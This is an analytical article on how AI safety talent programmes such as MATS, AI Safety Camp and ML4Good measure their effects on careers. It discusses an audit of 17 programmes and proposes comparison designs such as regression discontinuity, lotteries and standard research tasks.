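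However, the French programme helped people find jobs, whereas a fellowship also teaches them research. Some fellows start organisations that employ others, which can add jobs instead of redistributing them. The alumni's answers in 2025 suggest both effects. The greater skill they reported makes the field more capable, while a stronger CV, connections and a mentor's reference mainly help a person get ahead of other applicants. That help still saves employers time, because someone else has already screened the candidates, as Thomas-Walters agreed when a reader pointed this out.

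Employers could say who their second choice was and how much worse they expected that person to be, but hardly anyone has asked them. Thomas-Walters found one organisation that came close to asking, 80,000 Hours, which noted that 15 of its headhunting placements went to people the employer wasn't otherwise considering. This suggests that those people needed the help, but it doesn't show how good the runners-up were.

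A background can be common among successful researchers and still be a poor way to make a difference. If 50 good machine-learning graduates apply for a post, the one hired may add little, because the next-best applicant would have done nearly as well. A post that needs an unusual background might have only one suitable applicant, without whom nearly all of the work would not get done.

### An audit of 17 programmes

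In 2026, Thomas-Walters audited how 17 AI safety talent programmes measure their own effects. The programmes included MATS, AI Safety Camp, BlueDot Impact's introductory courses and Anthropic's fellowships. She used AI to search for published claims and extract the figures, then checked each figure against the live page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
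| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual relied on participants' own reports. BlueDot said that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but didn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, reported only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni were working in AI safety or security. Thomas-Walters described MATS as one of the most transparent of the 17 programmes.

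The audit counts only what programmes publish, so one that has done careful work privately scores the same as one that has done nothing. Fixing outcomes in advance is also a demanding standard for organisations that often began with a few staff. But a missing comparison group is hard to excuse as a reporting oversight, because a programme that had found its alumni doing much better than similar rejected applicants would have a strong reason to publish that.

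The audit led ML4Good, a training programme that wasn't on the list, to publish an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, an attempt to allow for people who hadn't replied, and a full cost per outcome. It had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to add one for its next cohort.

### AI Safety Camp's outside assessment

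AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks, was the only programme in the audit to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. In that assessment, carried out by the consultancy Arb Research, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many participants became researchers because of the camp.

Holton and Yagudin surveyed all past participants and got only 24 replies, about 10%, so they also traced the careers of 101 people from three of the camps, whether or not those people had replied. Of these, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting the camp project. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field and might have moved into safety anyway. Excluding them left 8 people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

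| Basis of the estimate | Share of participants who became researchers because of the camp |
|---|---|
| First publication after the camp | 21 of 101 (20.8%) |
| The same, without people who had relevant experience | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |
| The same, if no non-respondent was converted | 4 of 249 (1.6%) |

The final estimate was 5–10% of participants, with 70% confidence. With about 100 participants and costs of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, that works out to $6,000 to $60,000 for each new researcher.

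Of the 24 respondents, 17 (71%) had a job or a side project in AI safety. The 7.9% figure is about a ninth of that because it is meant to exclude people who would have been doing this work without the camp.

The estimate is still a guess about a counterfactual. Some of the 8 might have found another way in, and some of those left out might never have turned to safety without the camp. The stated confidence is also too high. With 8 successes among 101 people, sampling error alone gives a 70% interval of about 5% to 11%, without allowing for the possibility that the researchers misjudged who had needed the camp.

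The report discloses a conflict of interest, since Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, and it names one of the directors as a typical researcher among those who called the camp pivotal. The organisers could also comment before publication. Even so, the report gave an estimate as low as 1.6%, and the organisers published it.

### The case for how MATS evaluates itself

In a detailed reply to the audit, MATS director Ryan Kidd suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do the same. This is a fair answer to Thomas-Walters's remark that rigour seemed to fall as funding rose. MATS, which Kidd says has the most money of the group, is also an exception to her pattern.

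Kidd's main argument was that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including those who would have got there anyway. So it picks the strongest applicants, and he reasoned that any with a better option would take it. Speed could matter a lot if, as Kidd believes, AI that matches human abilities is only a few years away. Starting six months earlier adds about 17% to a career with three useful years left, but less than 2% to one with thirty.

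Fellows' decision to join MATS shows that they thought it was their best option, but not by how much. The evidence on speed comes from the same survey, in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters replied that speed would be easy to compare, because the time until someone's first job in the field can be observed for rejected applicants too. If two people want the same job, a faster start for one may also mean a slower start for the other.

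A programme probably has its largest effects through new organisations, which a count of placements would miss. Kidd quoted the founder of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, as saying that it would not exist without MATS. But AI Safety Camp's organisers list two founders and four employees of Apollo among their alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary. If so, each can truthfully claim full credit for Apollo, and a funder who adds up the claims will count it twice.

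Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds MATS, had investigated the programme's impact in detail several times without publishing the work. He would prefer an independent analysis by a capable team, but he doubted that outsiders would do better unless they understood AI safety strategy, and people who do are hard to hire. The unpublished work may be excellent, but nobody outside can check whether it used a comparison group. A reader also pointed out that choosing the best grants on offer is a different task from measuring what a programme caused.

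His hardest point to answer is that the real goal, a lower risk of catastrophe, can't be observed soon, and that shorter-term measures may mislead. He gave the dispute over RLHF as an example. But this objection applies to every measure, including the placement figures that programmes already publish. Finding out whether applicants MATS rejected now do the same jobs as those it accepted doesn't require settling whether RLHF was good for the world.

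## What better data would require

Programmes already have much of what they need to find out how their rejected applicants are doing. Thomas-Walters pointed out in her audit that they score applicants numerically and keep their contact details. Comparing rejected and admitted applicants would show what a programme does for its participants. To find out which backgrounds lead to success, the field would also need a record of everyone who tried.

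### Records that start with the application

A programme can record each applicant's degrees, discipline, jobs, earlier research and competition results before anyone knows whether the person will succeed. It has to word the questions the same way every year. MATS can't tell whether its share of doctoral applicants really fell in 2026, because a quarter of the answers are blank. The programme should also keep each score as it stood on the day of the decision, and the reason for each rejection. ML4Good already has seven versions of its rejection letter, including ones for people who are overqualified, too early in their careers or just short of a place, so it would only have to store which version it sent.

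It then has to follow everyone on the list, including people who later left the field. Thomas-Walters suggests checking 18 months after the decision whether each person works full-time on AI safety and whether they have published. Public sources show much of this, though Clay's experience with LinkedIn suggests they miss a lot of people. One reader of the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. For the 2,077 applicants who received no offer from MATS for summer 2026, that would cost about $104,000 if they all answered.

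The more people who can't be traced, the less the comparison can show. Suppose a programme traces 95% of the people it admitted and finds that half of those traced work in the field. It also traces 90% of the people it rejected and finds that 30% of those traced do. Depending on what the untraced people are doing, the true gap could be anywhere from 10.5 to 25.5 percentage points. Readers can calculate this range only if the programme publishes both response rates.

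Researchers can trace 90% or more of rejected applicants for some outcomes. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* covers a Harvard programme for junior medical researchers that turned down 378 applicants. The study team found publication data for 361 of them, or 96%.

Programmes should choose their outcome measures before a cohort starts, so that they can't later pick whichever one looks good. A programme could still run the comparison privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. Posting the plan publicly beforehand makes this harder to do unnoticed.

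Applicants supplied their details to get a place, so using those details to follow their careers is a new purpose. For past cohorts, Thomas-Walters recommends asking for fresh consent or documenting a legitimate interest in using the data, then removing names before the analysis. New applicants could consent by ticking a box when they apply. Some will refuse, so the programme should publish the number of refusals from each background. If people who expect to fail are more likely to refuse, the data will again have survivorship bias.

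### Judging the work blind

The number of jobs and papers is a poor measure of quality, so someone also has to assess the research without knowing the researcher's background or whether the programme admitted them. Removing names and affiliations helps, but assessors may still recognise a physicist's paper.

Even experienced judges disagree a great deal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked safety researchers to score AI-written proposals for safety research. Before any discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better about 53% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers then talked through their disagreements in pairs. After that, researchers from different pairs agreed 68% of the time, counting only the preferences they felt strongly about.

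If the judges' scores follow bell curves and correlate at r, the chance that two of them prefer the same proposal is:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An agreement rate of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, and 68% to about 0.54. If two judges' scores correlate at only 0.09, a programme would have to average the scores of about ten independent judges to reach a reliability of 0.5. Discussion seems an easier way to reach that level, especially as some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. However, part of the improvement came from dropping the preferences researchers were unsure about, and a study of backgrounds can't drop the people who are hard to judge. Finished research is probably easier to assess than a proposal, but nobody has published equivalent agreement rates for finished alignment research.

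### What organisations have started to do

The assessment that ML4Good published after the audit partly meets these standards. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it surveyed its alumni, though not before the cohorts ran.

Kairos, which runs AI safety training programmes and supports university groups, is building Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants. Several organisations in the United States are trying it out. People can see their own profiles, add to them and opt out at any time. The database is mainly meant to help employers find candidates, but Kairos also mentions tracking the impact of programmes as a possible use.

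A shared database could reveal when someone rejected by one programme later joined another, which no single programme's records show. It would be less useful for recording failure. People who have given up on the field have little reason to stay in a database for employers, so Kairos would need to keep at least an anonymous count, by background, of the people who leave.

Funders could require programmes to keep better records. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a funding round for organisations that help people into socially valuable careers in many fields. The round drew 474 applications, and Coefficient Giving found that applicants varied widely in how they monitored their outcomes. It is considering an internal project to set and share clearer standards. One of the 28 grants funds an effort to measure the long-term effects of a fellowship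 that places economists in governments.

### Regression discontinuity step by step

A regression discontinuity study needs only past scores, decisions and outcomes. Suppose a programme scores 400 applicants, admits the 100 who score at least 80, and checks 18 months later who works in AI safety.

| Score | Applicants | Decision | Working in AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 100 | Rejected | 15 (15%) |
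| 70–74 | 100 | Rejected | 20 (20%) |
| 75–79 | 100 | Rejected | 25 (25%) |
| 80–84 | 40 | Admitted | 18 (45%) |
| 85–89 | 40 | Admitted | 20 (50%) |
| 90–94 | 20 | Admitted | 11 (55%) |

49% of admitted applicants work in the field, compared with 20% of rejected applicants. The 29-point gap overstates the programme's effect, because applicants with higher scores do better whether or not they get in.

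Comparing only the two bands next to the cutoff reduces the gap to 20 percentage points (45% minus 25%). That still overstates the effect of admission, because people in the upper band score about five points higher on average. On both sides of the cutoff, the success rate rises by one percentage point with each extra point of score. Extending the two trends to the boundary at 79.5 gives success rates of 27.5% from below and 42.5% from above. The difference of 15 percentage points is the estimated effect of admission on people near the cutoff.

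This works if, without the programme, success would have risen smoothly with score across the cutoff. The assumption fails if reviewers raise a favourite's score from 79 to 81, or if some other opportunity uses the same cutoff. Warning signs would be an unusual number of applicants just above the cutoff, or a difference in degrees or earlier papers between people just above and just below it.

The estimate is also imprecise. With these numbers, the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +37 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 15-point effect would require four or five programmes of this size, so most programmes in the field would have to pool their data.

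### When the cutoff is blurred

Some applicants below a programme's cutoff get in, and some above it decline their place. A fuzzy regression discontinuity accounts for both. Suppose that 20% of applicants just below the cutoff join and 80% of those just above it do, and that the success rate is 9 percentage points higher just above the cutoff. Crossing the cutoff changes whether someone joins for only 60% of applicants, so the effect on them is 9 / 0.6, or 15 percentage points.

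The MATS summer 2026 cohort would be hard to analyse even this way, because several groups could reach the final stage without a high enough composite score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes these groups, which included 14 applicants with top coding-test results and 133 whom an AI system had matched to particular streams. Streams also ranked 8 of 14 former trainees of Neel Nanda who had failed the second stage.

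The published figures don't show where the cutoff was. MATS gives it as 0.00, but the 892 applicants it rejected at that stage averaged 1.78, and the 14 lowest scorers among those who advanced normally averaged 0.06. Perhaps some people advanced without a composite score and were recorded as zero. Streams ranked five of the coding-test exceptions and none of these 14, and MATS still concludes from that comparison that the exceptions added clear value.

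Comparing the last people to receive offers with the first on the waiting list might be more useful. Each stream ranked its own candidates, so MATS could make the comparison within each stream and pool the results. It would have to note which of the 63 people on the waiting list later got a place.

### Evidence from grants and fellowships

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used rankings in this way to study a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The funder applied a strict threshold, so every winner had scored higher than every loser. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers across many competitions.

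| Outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list didn't differ significantly in later funding, which suggests that the grant caused the difference. Yet winning produced no jump in publications or citations. A study that measured success only by papers would therefore have missed the grant's large effect on funding and professorships.

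Part of the funding gap arose because near misses were less likely than narrow winners to apply for the second grant. Among those who did apply, 25% of the near misses won (10 of 40), compared with 44% of the narrow winners (26 of 59). If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and kept the same success rate, about 15% of them would have won. By this calculation, the difference in application rates explains about a third of the 16-point gap.

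Other researchers have since repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and North America. Near the cutoff, 20% of funded applicants later won another grant, compared with 18% of unfunded applicants. The difference is in the same direction as the Dutch effect but far smaller, and most of these programmes had no strict threshold. A fellowship's effect could also vary a great deal between programmes.

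The same replication casts doubt on the finding that near misses go on to write better papers. Wang and colleagues had compared people who stayed active in the funding system. In the replication, the near misses' papers had more impact only among people who reapplied, and there was no clear difference when the researchers counted everyone near the funding line. They concluded that rejected scientists probably reapply mainly when their work is going well. Wang and colleagues also tested their result by removing the weakest winners, but this can't fully correct for the problem because there may be too few winners with records as good as those of the near misses who reapplied.

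The Harvard People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* is closer to the case of alignment fellowships. It uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American public service fellowships. It compares fellows with finalists who didn't take part, using professional profiles to follow their careers for up to 19 years.

Its method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. In an invented example, the share of fellows in government jobs rises from 20% to 70%, while the share of finalists rises from 15% to 35%. The estimated effect is the fellows' rise of 50 points minus the finalists' rise of 20, or 30 points. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, but not a difference that would have grown without the fellowship, for instance because the fellows were more determined to work in government.

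The People Lab's actual estimate was also 30 percentage points, for the year after the fellowship. The gap later shrank but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began. There was no clear evidence that fellows were more likely to have a job. Finalists more often worked in universities, consulting, law or other private companies. The fellowships therefore seem to have changed where people worked, which is what most AI safety programmes try to do.

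These studies suggest that 18 months is a minimum, because a single early check would have missed later changes in the funding gaps. The Dutch winners' lead in later funding grew from €40,000 after four years to €180,000 after eight. Among American biomedical scientists, Wang and colleagues found a funding gap of $0.29 million over the first five years that disappeared in the next five.

A study can follow rejected applicants and still be hard to interpret, as with the Harvard programme for medical researchers. Of 65 people the programme had accepted, 72% later won funding from the National Institutes of Health, compared with 58% of 180 it had rejected. The analysis covered only people who remained in clinical research, and it compared everyone above the admission cutoff with everyone below it, so the difference could come from the training, from good selection or from who stayed.

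### Admission by lottery

With a lottery, researchers don't have to guess how success would have risen across the admissions cutoff. Suppose a programme has 100 places. It admits the 70 applicants who are clearly strongest, then fills the other 30 places at random from 60 applicants it can't confidently rank. Researchers can then compare the 30 who won a place with the 30 who didn't, because the random draw makes the two groups alike on average.

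The comparison has to include everyone in the draw, even winners who turn the place down. If those winners mostly had better options, leaving them out would make the groups unequal again. The *July 2026 Global Monthly Newsletter* (2026) from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes people being randomly assigned "to be offered" training.

Thirty people in each group is too few. If 45% of the winners and 30% of the losers succeed, the interval around the 15-point gap extends about 24 points in either direction. An 80% chance of detecting that gap requires about 320 people, split evenly between winners and losers, which would take six lotteries of this size. The regression discontinuity in the example above needs about 1,750 records for the same precision.

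Even a programme that matters a great deal to its applicants can run a lottery. Malengo (2025), which runs an education programme in Germany, reported early results from a randomised trial among its applicants. Researchers had interviewed 318 applicants, 157 of them in the treatment group. The response rate was 81%, so even a good trial can lose about a fifth of its participants. The final sample will have at least 850.

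Readers of the audit disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair to applicants. One said it would be hard on people at a critical point in their careers. Another replied that the ranking of the best applicants is largely noise, so a lottery with rules known in advance might be fairer. He suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had been selected for the draw. The senior researcher's ratings of 60 newcomers, which often changed by more than a point, support the view that rankings near a cutoff are unreliable. They don't support drawing lots for every place, and the example above guarantees places to the clearest cases.

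Whichever design a programme uses, the people it rejects will go on to do other things. The Horizon Accelerator, which helps people into policy careers, invites its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop and puts them on lists for employers. Comparing participants with these applicants would measure how much more the accelerator helps than the workshop and lists do. That difference could be small even if both groups get a lot of help.

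### From programmes to backgrounds

All these designs estimate what a programme does, because admission is the thing that changes at the cutoff or in the draw. To learn about backgrounds, researchers would have to combine the results with success rates among all entrants and estimate the programme's effect separately for each background. In an invented example, they might find:

| Background | Success among all entrants | Success of those who just missed the programme | Success of those who just got in | Effect of the programme |
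|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 8% | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Physics | 3% | 15% | 35% | 20 points |

A programme should admit the machine-learning graduates if it wants a high placement rate, and the physicists if it wants to change as many careers as possible. Someone with a physics degree who is wondering whether to enter the field would take the 3% as a starting estimate. None of these figures measures the effect of the degrees themselves, because people who choose machine learning already differ from people who choose physics when they start their degrees.

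Estimating separate effects takes far more people. The difference between the effects in two equal halves of a sample has twice the margin of error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people, or about 1,280 in the lottery example.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British grant applicants, shows how such a comparison might look. In the whole sample, winning a grant led to more research income later but made no difference to other academic outputs. When the researchers analysed women and men separately, they found that women who won gained more citations and influence than women who didn't. That result doesn't by itself show that winning helped women more than men, so a study of backgrounds should directly test whether effects differ between groups.

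Nobody can assign degrees at random, but a scholarship panel that scores its applicants could compare those who narrowly won funding for a PhD with those who narrowly missed it. This would estimate the effect of funding a PhD, which is close to what a prospective student wants to know, but few of the applicants would go on to try alignment research.

### Standard research tasks

Outcomes such as jobs and papers favour some backgrounds over others. Researchers could compare backgrounds more directly if everyone did the same piece of research under the same conditions.

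*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a similar design to compare AI models with human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Participants describe experiments in words, and a fixed AI agent writes and runs the code. The agent isn't told whether a person or a model is directing it. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. Participants can see their score on one dataset, but their final score comes from another that they never see.

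This measures how well someone designs experiments and interprets results, separately from how well they write code. A script calculates the score, so a judge's taste or knowledge of the participant's background can't affect it.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, with at least two on each task. They report large differences among the experts but give no results by degree or discipline. A breakdown would have meant little with about three people per task. Their main measure of human performance uses only the best attempt at each task, which leaves out 16 of the 24 attempts that a comparison of backgrounds would need.

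The experts worked for a median of 67 hours, and each attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in pay. Testing the 194 people needed to find a correlation of 0.2 would cost about $1.8 million at that rate. This is a lot for a study, but it is about 4% of the $50 million that Coefficient Giving recently granted Kairos for two years. Shorter tasks would cost less but would probably be less reliable.

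A study of backgrounds should test a random sample of applicants before selection, since the 87 people who took the five-hour exercise for MATS had already passed two rounds of screening. Participants would also need a practice task, because otherwise people who already direct AI agents at work would have an advantage that has little to do with research judgement. The system that checked the experts' instructions rejected an average of 5.6 experiments per attempt, usually because the description was too vague, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten.

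The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. But the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best experts to reach the same results, at about a thirtieth of the cost. People who do alignment research today will usually have such a model, so the best measure of their future performance may be how much they add to it. A study could test this by including a second version of each task in which participants can use one.

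TasteVal also gives participants the problem and a clear, quick measure of progress, which much of alignment research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two AI models' results fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. No human experts attempted that version. A high score might therefore be a better predictor of success in empirical work, such as testing models, than of success in finding new approaches to the hard problems. Finding out would require following the later work of people who took the test.

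### Why programmes hesitate

Kidd had three main objections to randomising admission to MATS. First, he expects AI to match human abilities soon, so he thinks every cohort matters and that giving top mentors weaker fellows would waste the mentors' time. Second, the mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he sees them as the programme's main clients. Third, the most important results, such as new organisations, typically appear 6 to 18 months after a fellowship.

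These objections apply mainly to a lottery. As Thomas-Walters replied, a study of past applicants doesn't require programmes to admit a weaker cohort or mentors to take fellows they don't want. The wait for results is also shorter, because people who applied in 2024 have already had at least 18 months to find work or publish. Standard tasks could give results within weeks of a programme ending. Kairos also estimates that its most promising participants now take 5 to 9 months to start having an impact, down from one to three years, although it describes that group only loosely.

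Mentors could also use a lottery only when they can't decide between two candidates, and otherwise choose as they do now. This would produce few comparisons per cohort, but no mentor would have to take a candidate they thought was worse.

Kidd was also unsure that a trial would change many decisions, beyond showing how fellowships compare with other uses of the money. The reader who had proposed the trial, drawing on experience in global health, replied that it would show how the programme helps. MATS might find, for example, that its fellows get more jobs but not better ones. That seems useful to know, since MATS could change its training within months.

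Small cohorts are an obstacle, but some programmes are growing quickly. SPAR, a research programme that Kairos runs, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people. If SPAR kept consistent scores, a single round might be large enough for a regression discontinuity. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data, which would make it harder to see how well each one does. Scores also mean different things in different programmes. They can even vary within one selection panel: someone who had run a hiring round in industry recalled that panel members had used the same labels for different criteria, and that this wasn't visible in the final scores. Measuring each applicant's distance from their own programme's cutoff would partly solve the problem.

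Some programmes admit everyone who meets a fixed standard. ML4Good, for example, might have room for 25 people but take only the 15 who pass, according to someone who has worked with it. A lottery makes little sense there, because no qualified applicant misses out. A regression discontinuity can still work, because the standard is a cutoff.

He also raised the harder problem that a cutoff study would leave out his programme's best three participants. The programme exists mostly for them, and they often achieve more than the other twelve together. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme's effect may be largest near the cutoff.

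She may be right about who gets a job, but the total effect also depends on how much each person achieves. Suppose each of the best three produces 50 units of useful research and the programme raises that by 10%, while each of the other twelve produces one unit and the programme raises that by 30%. The best three gain 15 units between them and the others gain 3.6, for a total of 18.6. A cutoff study would find a gain of 0.3 per person, which implies 4.5 for the whole cohort, about a quarter of the true effect.

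Programmes in which mentors choose their own applicants partly avoid this problem. A popular mentor with two places might turn down someone who would have been another mentor's first choice, so some very strong applicants narrowly miss out. Each cohort would have only a handful of them, and many would find a place elsewhere, so learning much from them could take years of records from several programmes.
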